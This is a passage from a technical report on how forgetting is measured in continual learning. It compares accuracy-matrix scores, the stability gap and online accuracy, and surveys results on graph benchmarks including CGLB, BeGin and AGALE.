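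**Intransigence**, the other score that Chaudhry and colleagues introduced, measures failure to learn. For task $k$ it is

$$I_k = R^*_k - R_{k,k},$$

where $R^*_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained jointly on tasks 1 to $k$. If the reference scored 94 on task 2 in the example, intransigence there would be 4 points. A strong penalty on weight changes usually lowers forgetting and raises intransigence, so the two scores are most useful together. The reference model makes intransigence expensive, however, since it requires a separate round of joint training for every task.

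### Shared names and opposite signs

Papers often use the same name for different calculations, so a reader who compares scores across papers needs to check the formulas.

"Accuracy" can refer to several different averages of the matrix. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that some papers call the mean of the last row "last accuracy". It also reports average incremental accuracy, which is the mean accuracy on the tasks seen so far, computed after each round of training and then averaged across rounds. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a test built from real-world images, averages the diagonal and everything below it. Both averages are usually higher than the mean of the last row because they include early tests, when the model had few earlier tasks to retain.

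CLEAR computes backward transfer by averaging the entries below the diagonal without subtracting anything, so its score is an average accuracy rather than a change in accuracy. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's subtraction and calls the result "negative backward transfer", for which lower is better.

Papers also define forgetting in different ways. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) cite Chaudhry and colleagues for their forgetting score but measure the drop from the accuracy just after training. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) divides each drop by the starting accuracy. A fall from 100% to 80% is larger in points than a fall from 40% to 30% but smaller as a share of the starting accuracy, so this division can change which loss looks worse. In the graph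 benchmark *DRIFT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the final score from the peak, which gives a positive number, but print the results as negative numbers. They also divide by the total number of tasks, including the last, which has had little or no time to be forgotten.

The table applies these formulas to the three-task example.

| Name | Calculation | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
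| Average accuracy | Mean of the last row | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 75.7 |
| Average incremental accuracy | Mean over tasks seen so far, averaged over all rows | *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* | 88.1 |
| Accuracy | Mean of the diagonal and all entries below it | *The CLEAR Benchmark* | 84.8 |
| Backward transfer | Last row minus diagonal | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −25 |
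| Backward transfer | Mean of all entries below the diagonal | *The CLEAR Benchmark* | 77.3 |
| Negative backward transfer | Diagonal minus last row | *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* | 25 |
| Forgetting | Best earlier score minus last row | Chaudhry and colleagues | 26 |
| Forgetting | Drop as a share of the score just after training | *Putting a Face to Forgetting* | 26.8% |
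| Forgetting | Peak minus last row, divided by all three tasks | Sun and colleagues | 17.3, printed as −17.3 |

Forward transfer has at least three other meanings. *FreeMOCA* (2026) averages the entries above the diagonal without subtracting a baseline, so a model that guesses on two-class tasks scores 50 instead of 0. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares accuracy just after training on a task with that of a separate model trained on that task alone. This measures whether earlier tasks help the model learn a new one, rather than whether it can do the new one untrained. On a split version of CIFAR, the paper's method gained 6.1 points by this measure and EWC gained 0.2. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats forward transfer as learning faster than a model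 trained from scratch. Some tests of language-model agents instead report gain, which compares an agent that keeps what it gathered on earlier problems with the same agent starting each problem afresh.

### What the scores hide

A model that never learns anything and scores 50% on every test has backward transfer and forgetting scores of 0, which most continual learning methods never achieve. Its failure to learn shows up in its intransigence, which would be 45 points if the reference model scored 95%. Real cases of this kind occur in graph benchmarks.

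The three scores are linked by a simple identity. Some papers, including *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026), report the mean of the diagonal as "learning accuracy". The formulas above then imply

$$\text{average accuracy} = \text{learning accuracy} + \frac{T-1}{T}\times\text{backward transfer}.$$

In the example, learning accuracy is 92.3%, and subtracting 2/3 × 25 gives an average accuracy of 75.7%. A method that learns well but forgets a lot can have the same average accuracy as one that learns little but retains it.

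Backward transfer can be misleading without average accuracy and learning accuracy, as an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows. They trained networks on 20 tasks, each with MNIST digits rotated by a different angle, and showed each example once. EWC had slightly higher average accuracy than plain sequential training, which has no protection against forgetting (55% against 53%), even though its backward transfer was worse (−19 points against −8). By the identity, EWC's learning accuracy was about 73%, against 61% for plain training, so it had more accuracy to lose. When plain training made five passes over each task instead of one, its learning accuracy rose to about 81%, but its backward transfer fell to −40 and its average accuracy dropped to 43%.

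*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* warns that any method that restrains learning on the current task can score well on backward transfer, so it treats average accuracy as sufficient for its main results. Average accuracy doesn't reward a model for learning nothing, but it hides how the losses are spread across tasks. A model that ends with accuracies of 60%, 75% and 92% on three tasks has the same average as one that ends with 76%, 76% and 75%, although only the first has a task on which it does little better than chance. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Publishing the whole matrix would show the loss on each task, and for ten tasks it needs only a ten-by-ten table.

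An unweighted average over tasks can also give small tasks too much influence. Suppose a network trains on one task of 50 classes and then on ten tasks of 5 classes each, and ends with 60% accuracy on the first task and 30% on each of the others. The mean over tasks is 32.7%, but the network classifies 45% of a balanced test set correctly. Masana and colleagues therefore weight the average by the number of classes when tasks differ in size.

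Masana and colleagues also found forgetting and intransigence less useful in the class-incremental scenario, because the test gets harder as classes accumulate. They therefore rely mainly on average accuracy. On Split MNIST, the accuracy of guessing falls from 50% after the first task to 10% after the fifth. A network that always guesses would show 40 points of forgetting on the first task without having learned anything about it. For a real network, the forgetting score does not distinguish this added difficulty from actual loss. An alternative is to compare each entry in the matrix with the accuracy of a jointly trained model choosing among the same classes.

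Accuracy also doesn't distinguish near misses from total failures. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-class example in which two models misclassify the same image. One assigns a probability of 48% to the right class and 49% to a wrong one, while the other assigns 5% and 70%. The two models can have identical accuracy matrices even though only the first came close to keeping the right answer.

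Anwar and colleagues propose six scores based on these probabilities. The confusion margin, the simplest to interpret, is 1 plus the probability of the right class minus the highest probability given to any class. It is 0.99 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. They trained a network with replay on Split CIFAR-100, in five tasks of 20 classes each, and tested each class after every pass through the data. On the 31 occasions when accuracy on a class was exactly 0%, half of the confusion margins were between 0.32 and 0.50, and some reached 0.85.

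This extra detail can help in choosing which examples to replay. When Anwar and colleagues replayed more examples from classes whose scores had changed most over recent passes, final accuracy rose from 36.3% to as much as 41.9%. Tracking changes in accuracy instead gave 37.8%, while tracking training loss worked about as well as the new scores, at 41.4%. Researchers could therefore get much of the benefit of a finer measure of forgetting by reporting the loss on each earlier task.

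A higher probability for the right answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is easy to recover. A more direct check is to measure "savings", meaning how quickly the model relearns. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) does this.

### The stability gap

The accuracy matrix records the model's accuracy only at task boundaries. If accuracy on old tasks collapses during training and recovers before the next boundary, none of the scores above will change. De Lange and colleagues found that this happens regularly and called the temporary collapse the stability gap.

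One study trained networks with experience replay on four sequences of tasks and tested them after every training step, using 1,000 test images per task. Three of the sequences were class-incremental: Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Split MiniImagenet, which divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks. The fourth, Mini-DomainNet, was domain-incremental and moved between clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. On all four, accuracy on the first task fell sharply soon after a new task began and then partly recovered, but tests at the boundaries between tasks showed only a gentle decline.

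To measure the depth of the drop, they take the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network learned it, then average these minimums. Write $A_j(n)$ for accuracy on task $j$ after training step $n$. During task $k$,

$$\text{average minimum accuracy} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\min_n A_j(n),$$

where $n$ runs from the end of task $j$ to the present. Worst-case accuracy combines this with accuracy on the current task, which has a weight of $1/k$. It can't exceed average accuracy at the end of the task, so it gives a lower bound.

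On Split MiniImagenet, average accuracy was 32.9% at the end, while average minimum accuracy was 0.5% and worst-case accuracy 4.1%. The minimum depends heavily on how often the experimenter tests:

| Sequence | Training steps per task | Minimum, tested every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | about 500 | 73.0% | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | about 400 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
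| Split MiniImagenet | about 200 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 300 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 15.8% |

On Split MNIST, testing every 100 steps misses most of the drop in accuracy. A small test set exaggerates the drop, because noise lowers the minimum. With 100 test images per task instead of 1,000, the Split MNIST minimum was 69.4%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable across papers only when the models were tested equally often and on similar numbers of images.

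The gap grows when consecutive tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by a fixed angle from each of three tasks to the next. Increasing the angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered average accuracy by 6.6 points and average minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Replay has almost no effect at the moment the task changes, so it does not prevent the drop. By the end of a task, the network fits its stored examples well, and their gradients are close to zero. The first updates after the change therefore come almost entirely from the new task. As these updates increase the error on the stored examples, the gradients from those examples grow and the network relearns them. EWC and LwF have a similar weakness because the weights and outputs they protect have not yet changed on the first step, so there is nothing to correct. De Lange and colleagues observed the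 drop with both methods. Methods that freeze the weights of old tasks avoid it.

The two-weight model from the start of this report shows the same effect. After training on task A, its weights are (0.5, 0.5). If we then train it on A and B together, which is equivalent to perfect replay, the gradient for A is zero at first, so the first step only lowers $w_1$ to improve the answer to B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the answer to A falls from 1 to about 0.85 in three steps, then climbs back towards 1 as $w_2$ rises and the weights approach (0, 1). Someone who tested the model only before and after this training would find no forgetting.

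The drop in this model is avoidable. The two weights sum to 1 everywhere on the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), so a model that moved along that line would answer A correctly throughout. Gradient descent takes a different path because it follows the steepest slope at each step.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found similar behaviour in agents that learn by acting. Their agents learned to balance a simulated pole in three tasks that differed only in how the experimenters rotated or reflected the agent's four sensor readings. After each change of task, the agents trained on all the tasks they had met so far, in equal proportions. With each of the four learning algorithms, performance on an earlier task still dropped sharply after at least one change, then partly or fully recovered.

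Pusch and colleagues also tested agents whose weights lay on a straight line between those at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along this line, even though it had dropped sharply during training. For the other two, there were large drops along the line as well. The optimizer's path therefore explains much of the gap in some cases, but a straight path would not always remove it.

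*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) substantially reduces the drop by gradually increasing the weight of the new task's examples instead of switching at once. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) finds the gap most evident with optimizers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because they overshoot when the task changes. Momentum can't be the whole cause, since the two-weight model has none and Pusch and colleagues reset their optimizers whenever the task changes.

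The temporary collapse in accuracy does not affect users if a company updates a model offline and releases it only after training ends. But an agent that keeps acting while it learns may make serious mistakes during those few training steps, and a good score at the next task boundary does not undo them.

### Scoring a whole stream

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had already suggested in 2017 that researchers could add rows to the matrix by testing more often, until each column became a learning curve. One way to summarize such curves is the area under the accuracy curve, which *Continual Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2023) credits to Koh and colleagues (2022). The experimenter measures average accuracy at $M$ evenly spaced points in the stream and takes the mean:

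$$A_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar{A}(m\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the interval between tests and $\bar{A}(m\Delta)$ is average accuracy at the $m$-th test. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), for example, tests its models after every 1,000 training examples. The formula doesn't refer to task boundaries, whose placement by the experimenter affects the older scores.

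This score favors models that are accurate throughout training. A model that scores 90%, 90%, 90% and 70% on four tests gets 85%, while one that scores 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% gets 50%, even though its final accuracy is higher. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) uses a similar average because a method can exploit a single test at the end, for example by storing examples during the stream and doing all its training just before the test, which would make it useless until then. *MANGO* (2026) reports this kind of average alongside worst-case accuracy, and argues that backward transfer is less informative when a model sees each example only once, because cautious updates can bring it close to zero.

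The result depends on which tasks the experimenter includes in each test. *New Insights* counts only the tasks seen so far, whereas Sun and colleagues count all of them from the start. A learner might master 20 equally sized tasks one by one, forget nothing and know nothing about a task before training on it. Tested after each task, it would average 100% under the first rule and 52.5% under the second. The second rule therefore makes part of the gap between a continual learner and a jointly trained model unavoidable, even without forgetting.

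The area can also miss a short collapse. If accuracy falls by 90 points for 10 of 500 steps, the mean drops by only 1.8 points, so detecting a stability gap still requires worst-case accuracy.

Some researchers avoid separate test sets altogether. When a new example arrives, the model first predicts its label, the experimenter records whether the prediction is right, and the model then trains on the example. The running share of correct predictions, called online accuracy, is

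$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\left[(t-1)A_{t-1} + a_t\right],$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the latest prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every prediction concerns an example the model has not trained on, and the method needs no task labels or boundaries. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) adds a cost for slow training. While a slow method is still updating, new examples keep arriving, and it has to predict them with an older version of the model.

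Online accuracy measures how well a model classifies the next data in a stream, which may require very little memory. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a "blind" classifier that does not use the images and only repeats the last label. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing, evidently because photographs of the same place tend to arrive together.

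Hammoud and colleagues then built a neural network to exploit this pattern, training only its last layer and only on the most recent examples. Its online accuracy on the landmark stream was 82%, far above that of the existing methods they tested. But its final accuracy on held-out images from the whole stream was 5%. They call this second score "backward transfer", although it is a level of accuracy, not a change in accuracy.

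To fix this, they test each model on examples from slightly later in the stream. They choose the shortest delay at which the blind classifier falls to near-random accuracy, so that repeating recent labels no longer helps but the data has changed as little as possible. On this measure, called "near-future accuracy", several leading methods scored much lower than before, and methods designed to retain old information did best. The apparent conflict between adapting quickly and remembering had come largely from the order of the stream.

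## How forgetting is tested on graphs

A test photograph stays the same when later tasks are added, so if accuracy on old photographs falls, either the model has changed or it has more answers to choose from. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links, called edges, and a model usually classifies a node partly from the nodes linked to it. A later task that adds nodes and edges can therefore change the information the model uses to classify an old node, which can also lower accuracy.

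Most graph benchmarks use one of two problems. In node classification, the model labels the nodes of one large graph. For example, the nodes may be scientific papers, with citations as edges and research fields as labels. In graph classification, the model labels whole graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges.

### How a graph neural network uses neighbours

A graph neural network describes each node with a list of numbers, which starts out as the node's own features. Each layer then computes a new list for the node by combining its neighbours' lists. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TAAM*, write one layer as

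$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} a_{ij}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\, W^{(l)}\Big),$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list for node $i$ after layer $l$, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours (usually including the node itself), $a_{ij}$ sets how much each neighbour counts, $W^{(l)}$ holds the trainable weights and $\sigma$ is a simple function. After one layer, a node's list reflects its neighbours. After two, it also reflects their neighbours, so the prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away.

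Adding nodes and edges to a graph can look like forgetting, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each paper has one feature, which is 1 if it uses the vocabulary of physics and 0 if it doesn't. The model averages this feature over a paper and its neighbours, and labels the paper "physics" if the result is above 0.5. A physics paper with one physics neighbour gets an average of 1. A later task then adds three biology papers that cite it, and the average falls to (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4. The model now misclassifies the paper, although none of its weights have changed. This error would lower backward transfer and so be counted as forgetting.

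The new edges can also help the model. While it trains on the biology papers, it combines their features with those of the physics papers they cite, so the old data still influences training, though without its labels. Edges between nodes from different tasks are called inter-task edges, and experimenters have to decide whether to keep them.

### The CGLB benchmark

*CGLB* (Zhang, Song and Tao, 2022) introduced a benchmark that many later papers use. For node classification, it takes four public graphs and splits the classes of each into pairs, following the order in the original dataset, with each pair forming one task.

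| Dataset | What it represents | Nodes | Classes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | Papers and citations | 19,793 | 70 | 35 |
| Arxiv | Papers and citations | 169,343 | 40 | 20 |
| Reddit | Posts on a discussion site | 227,853 | 40 | 20 |
| Products | Amazon products bought together | 2,449,028 | 46 | 23 |

Zhang and colleagues chose two classes per task to make the sequences as long as possible, because they expected more tasks to cause more forgetting. They also left out new nodes from old classes. They acknowledge that a growing citation network would normally contain such nodes, but including them would make forgetting much easier to avoid. Later benchmarks often start from similar splits. Sun and colleagues, for example, use one to build streams without visible task boundaries.

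The main experiments use a graph convolutional network (GCN) with two layers. The comparison includes plain sequential training, which graph papers call the "bare model", joint training, and two methods familiar from image benchmarks, EWC and LwF. It also includes four others:

- Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) penalizes changes to weights, as EWC does, but judges a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the network's outputs.
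- Topology-aware Weight Preserving (TWP) also protects the weights that matter for combining information from neighbours.
- Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores old examples and adjusts each update so that it does not increase the loss on them.
- Experience Replay GNN (ER-GNN) stores selected nodes from old tasks and replays them.

The table gives average accuracy after the last task, in per cent, with all inter-task edges removed.

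| Method | CoraFull: task | CoraFull: class | Arxiv: task | Arxiv: class | Reddit: task | Reddit: class | Products: task | Products: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 58.0 | 2.9 | 61.7 | 4.9 | 73.6 | 5.1 | 67.6 | 3.4 |
| EWC | 78.9 | 15.2 | 78.8 | 4.9 | 91.5 | 10.6 | 90.1 | 3.3 |
| MAS | 93.0 | 12.3 | 88.4 | 4.9 | 98.6 | 13.1 | 91.2 | 15.0 |
| GEM | 91.6 | 7.9 | 87.3 | 4.8 | 91.6 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 5.5 |
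| TWP | 92.2 | 20.9 | 86.0 | 4.9 | 87.4 | 13.5 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
| LwF | 56.1 | 2.0 | 84.2 | 4.9 | 80.9 | 4.5 | 66.5 | 3.1 |
| ER-GNN | 90.6 | 3.0 | 86.7 | 30.3 | 98.9 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 24.5 |
| Joint training | 95.2 | 80.6 | 90.3 | 46.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 91.8 | 71.5 |

As with images, most methods do well in the task-incremental scenario and badly in the class-incremental one. On CoraFull, MAS falls from 93.0% to 12.3%. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the model must choose among 70 classes instead of two, but with the same change, joint training falls only from 95.2% to 80.6%. On Arxiv, having more classes to choose from matters more, since even joint training drops from 90.3% to 46.4%.

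As on Split MNIST, many of the low class-incremental scores are close to what a model would get by knowing only the last task. That score is 5% on Arxiv (100 / 20 tasks), 2.9% on CoraFull (35 tasks) and 4.3% on Products (23 tasks). On Arxiv, plain sequential training, EWC, MAS, TWP and LwF all score 4.9%. Small differences near these values are weak evidence of how well a method protects old knowledge.

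A very low final score can also hide good performance earlier in the task sequence. ER-GNN ends at 3.0% on CoraFull, but Zhang, Song and Tao report in the appendix to *CGLB* that its accuracy matrix shows good retention early on and a drastic decline as more tasks arrive. On a shorter sequence, it might have been among the better methods.

The scoring rule also adds some noise. Zhang and colleagues compute accuracy within each class and then average over the classes, so that large classes do not dominate. But class sizes in Products range from 6 nodes to 668,950. With 20% of nodes reserved for testing, the smallest class has about one test node. That node determines half of the accuracy on its task and can move the average over 23 tasks by 2.2 points, which is the entire difference between MAS and ER-GNN on task-incremental Products.

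The choice of network also affects the results. The CGLB appendix tests two designs besides the GCN on task-incremental Arxiv, although a 2025 review, *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems*, criticizes the benchmark for using only a GCN. LwF's score falls from 84.2% with the GCN to 54.5% with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. EWC's score falls from 78.8% with the GCN to 63.2% with a graph isomorphism network. Both of the lower scores are worse than those from plain training of the same network.

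### Low forgetting without much learning

CGLB also reports "average forgetting", which is another name for backward transfer, so negative values mean forgetting. On class-incremental Reddit, MAS has a much better score than EWC (−35.2 points compared with −92.9), but its final accuracy is only 2.5 points higher (13.1% compared with 10.6%).

The discrepancy is explained by learning accuracy, a method's average accuracy just after training on each task, which can be calculated from average accuracy and backward transfer. On Reddit, which has 20 tasks, the learning accuracy of MAS was 13.1 + (19/20) × 35.2, or about 47%, while that of EWC was about 99%.

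MAS learned less, so it had less to forget. Its penalty on weight changes protected performance on old tasks but made new ones harder to learn, a failure that intransigence measures. Zhang and colleagues observe this in the accuracy matrices for CoraFull, where MAS, GEM and TWP have lower values on the diagonal than plain training.

LwF shows the same problem on Aromaticity, a set of molecules that CGLB divides into 15 tasks. In the class-incremental scenario, its backward transfer is −16.1, by far the best of any method tested on it, but its final accuracy is 5.7%, below the floor of 6.7%. Its accuracy on each task just after learning it averaged only about 21%.

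Positive backward transfer can mislead too. ER-GNN has +11.4 on task-incremental Arxiv, with a final accuracy of 86.7%, so its accuracy just after training on each task averaged only about 76%. The gain probably came from replay, which continued the training on tasks the network had not finished learning, rather than from what the network learned on new subjects.

### What inter-task edges change

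Zhang and colleagues repeated the task-incremental experiments with the inter-task edges kept. Products shows how much this decision can matter.

| Method | Accuracy without edges | Accuracy with edges | Backward transfer without edges | Backward transfer with edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 67.6% | 60.4% | −25.4 | −31.5 |
| EWC | 90.1% | 73.6% | −0.7 | −25.2 |
| MAS | 91.2% | 78.3% | −0.5 | −0.2 |
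| GEM | 87.8% | 80.6% | −2.9 | −9.0 |
| TWP | 90.3% | 88.2% | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| LwF | 66.5% | 71.4% | −26.3 | −26.1 |
| ER-GNN | 89.0% | 88.9% | −2.5 | +0.6 |
| Joint training | 91.8% | 87.6% | – | – |

MAS ranks first among the continual learning methods and ER-GNN ranks fourth when the edges are left out. The two swap places when the edges are included, so a researcher who tested only one version could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

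MAS and EWC both lose many points, but for different reasons. EWC forgets much more when the edges are present. MAS still forgets almost nothing, so its loss must come from learning the tasks less well initially, reaching about 78% instead of 92%.

Zhang and colleagues identify three effects of the edges. The edges change the neighbourhoods of old nodes, which can make earlier learning out of date. They also carry information from old tasks into training on new ones, which may reduce forgetting. They give the model more information about each node's surroundings, which may or may not help.

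Joint training has all the tasks from the start, so it helps isolate the last of these effects. Adding the edges lowers its accuracy on Products by 4.2 points but raises it on CoraFull by 0.2. Some of the decline on Products is therefore not caused by continual learning. Joint training also scores below both ER-GNN and TWP, so it is not a reliable upper limit when the edges are present.

Neither version is clearly right. A company that updates a model of its own social network still has the old users and their links, so removing those links would be artificial. But if the company has had to delete the old data, a test that keeps the links gives the model information it would not have in practice.

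### When each example is a whole graph

Separate graphs have no edges between them, so graph classification avoids these problems and resembles the image benchmarks more closely. Carta, Cossu and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first such tests in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*. They used versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which each image is a graph, with small patches of similar pixels as nodes and edges between patches that are close together. Their third dataset, OGBG-PPA, contains networks of associated proteins, and the model must identify which of 37 groups of species each network comes from.

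The tests were all class-incremental. They compared a graph network with a baseline that ignores the edges, processing each node separately and averaging the results. The replay method stored 1,000 examples.

| Dataset | Model | Plain training | EWC | LwF | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ignores edges | 19.6% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 86.1% |
| MNIST | Graph network | 19.2% | 19.0% | 32.6% | 79.5% |
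| CIFAR-10 | Ignores edges | 17.5% | 17.5% | 26.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Graph network | 17.1% | 17.1% | 24.1% | 39.6% |
| OGBG-PPA | Ignores edges | 14.5% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 56.0% |
| OGBG-PPA | Graph network | 14.5% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 56.3% |

The methods rank as they do on Split MNIST. EWC does no better than plain training, LwF helps a little, and replay helps most. Surprisingly, the graph network has almost no advantage over the model that ignores the edges, although graph networks do better when they train on all the data at once.

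Carta and colleagues suggest two explanations. The patterns of neighbours may differ so much between classes that what the network learns from one task is useless for the next. Or two classes may be so easy to tell apart that the network relies on the nodes' features and never learns to use the edges. As a check, they added a penalty that encouraged the network to preserve information about the edges. With replay, this raised accuracy from 39.6% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10 but by only one or two points on the other datasets. Such a benchmark may therefore measure forgetting in general without revealing much about graphs.

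In two of CGLB's molecule datasets, SIDER and Tox21, each task is to predict whether a molecule has a certain property, such as a side effect or a form of toxicity, and the same molecule can appear in several tasks. Each answer is yes or no, so the task-incremental and class-incremental scenarios are the same. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On SIDER, plain training scores 0.577 and joint training 0.692, which leaves little room to distinguish between methods. Aromaticity, another of the molecule datasets, leaves far more room, since joint training reaches 77.2% in the class-incremental scenario and no continual learning method exceeds 9.3%.

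### Tasks based on time, domain and links

Ko, Kang and Shin (2022), in *BeGin*, object that new classes and new parts of the graph always arrive together in CGLB, so an experimenter cannot tell which caused a drop in accuracy. In BeGin's task-incremental and class-incremental tests of node classification, the graph stays fixed and only the labelled nodes and classes change. Old nodes keep the same neighbours, so the problem in the physics example cannot arise. The drawback is that the model has the whole graph from the beginning, including nodes whose labels it will learn only later.

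BeGin covers 23 combinations of dataset and setting, drawn from 14 datasets. It includes node and graph classification as well as problems about links, such as predicting which authors will write a paper together. Some of its domain-incremental tests divide proteins by species or molecules by structural similarity.

Its time-incremental setting follows the order in which the data appeared. For example, it divides Arxiv into 11 tasks by publication year. The graph grows from one task to the next, and the same research fields can recur. This is closer to how a citation network grows than a sequence in which each field appears in only one task. Ko and colleagues also retest the model on earlier periods, which they argue is useful when patterns are seasonal.

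Ko and colleagues also separate the code that scores a model from the code that trains it. After each task, the training code receives a set of questions and returns answers without access to the correct ones. They consider this necessary because graph experiments reuse the same nodes across tasks, which makes it easy to leak information by mistake.

Recurring classes appear to make forgetting much less severe. *CoPE-CGL* (Lim and Lee, 2026) tested three graphs divided by time, in which nodes, edges and classes from earlier tasks can reappear. Plain sequential training scored 67.4% on Kindle, 65.7% on DBLP and 59.3% on ACM, compared with 85.3%, 88.1% and 77.4% for joint training. In the same paper, plain sequential training scored between 3% and 7% on the four CGLB graphs. The comparison isn't exact, because the graphs divided by time have only four to six classes, which also raises the score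 from guessing. But the result fits the finding by Evron and colleagues that repetition reduces forgetting in linear models.

### Nodes with several labels

In most benchmarks, every node has exactly one label, so it belongs to exactly one task. But a researcher in a co-author network may work in several fields, and a protein may have several functions. *AGALE* (Zhao, Hanjalic and Khosla, 2024) introduces a benchmark for such graphs, in which the same node can appear in several tasks, with different labels and neighbours each time.

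CGLB splits the nodes of each class separately into training and test sets. This risks leakage, because a node that belongs to two classes in the same task could end up in the training set for one and the test set for the other. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues assign nodes to the smallest class first and never reassign them within a task. They also average results over three random class orders instead of using one fixed order, and they remove all edges between tasks.

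In their results, plain training beats joint training on all three graphs in both the task-incremental and class-incremental scenarios, which reverses the usual order. On Yelp, a graph of reviews with 100 classes, plain training scores 54.9% and 55.8% respectively, while joint training scores 13.8%.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by label homophily, which is how much the labels of linked nodes overlap. For two linked nodes with label sets $Y_i$ and $Y_j$, the overlap is

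$$\frac{|Y_i \cap Y_j|}{|Y_i \cup Y_j|},$$

and the homophily of a graph is the average over all its edges. Suppose that one researcher works in fields A and B, and a co-author in B and C. Their overlap is 1/3. In a task that contains only A and B, the co-author's label C disappears and the overlap rises to 1/2. On a graph of proteins called PCG, homophily is 0.17 for the whole graph but averages 0.64 for the task-incremental subgraphs. Graph networks tend to do better when linked nodes have similar labels, so each task is easier than the full problem that joint training faces. In the class-incremental scenario, the targets for a node also include its labels from earlier tasks, so the model gets some repeated practice.

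The scoring method probably contributes too. Zhao and colleagues use average precision, on which a random ranking scores roughly the share of nodes that have the label. In a task with two classes, every node has at least one of the two labels, so this share averages at least 50%. In the full Yelp graph, a node has about 9 of the 100 labels, so the share averages about 9%. By this estimate, plain and joint training each score only about 5 points above a random ranking on Yelp. Their scores come from problems of different difficulty, so they do not show that learning in sequence is better than learning everything together.

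### Recent class-incremental results

Class-incremental scores on the CGLB graphs have risen sharply since 2022. Lim and Lee compared their method, CoPE-CGL, with eleven earlier ones on graphs with inter-task edges removed. The table shows some of their results.

| Method | Approach | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | No protection | 3.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
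| ER-GNN | Replays stored nodes | 72.3% | 65.6% | 88.9% | 39.0% |
| CaT | Replays small synthetic graphs | 82.1% | 67.3% | 96.9% | 69.7% |
| TAAM | Separate parameters per task | 89.1% | 83.0% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| TPP | Separate parameters per task | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| SAFER | Separate parameters per task | 95.1% | 93.3% | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| CoPE-CGL | Separate parameters per task | 95.8% | 95.2% | 99.6% | 96.7% |

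Baseline scores vary so much between papers that only comparisons within a single paper are safe. On class-incremental CoraFull, ER-GNN scored 3.0% in CGLB, 34.5% in a 2024 comparison and 72.3% in Lim and Lee's paper. On Reddit, LwF scored 4.5% in CGLB and 86.6% in the 2024 comparison. Differences in the networks, tuning and number of stored nodes could all contribute.

The best results in the table are also puzzling. On Arxiv, a method that sees the tasks one at a time reaches 95%, but joint training scored only 46.4% in CGLB and 60.5% in one of Lim and Lee's experiments.

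### Recovering the task from the test graph

The answer lies in how these benchmarks present the test nodes. Niu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Replay-and-Forget-Free Graph Class-Incremental Learning*, introduced TPP, one of the methods in the table. They start from the fact that class-incremental classification consists of two problems, identifying the task and then choosing a class within it:

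$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } t \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, t)\; P(t \mid x).$$

If the model can identify the task with certainty, only the first factor remains, and the problem becomes task-incremental.

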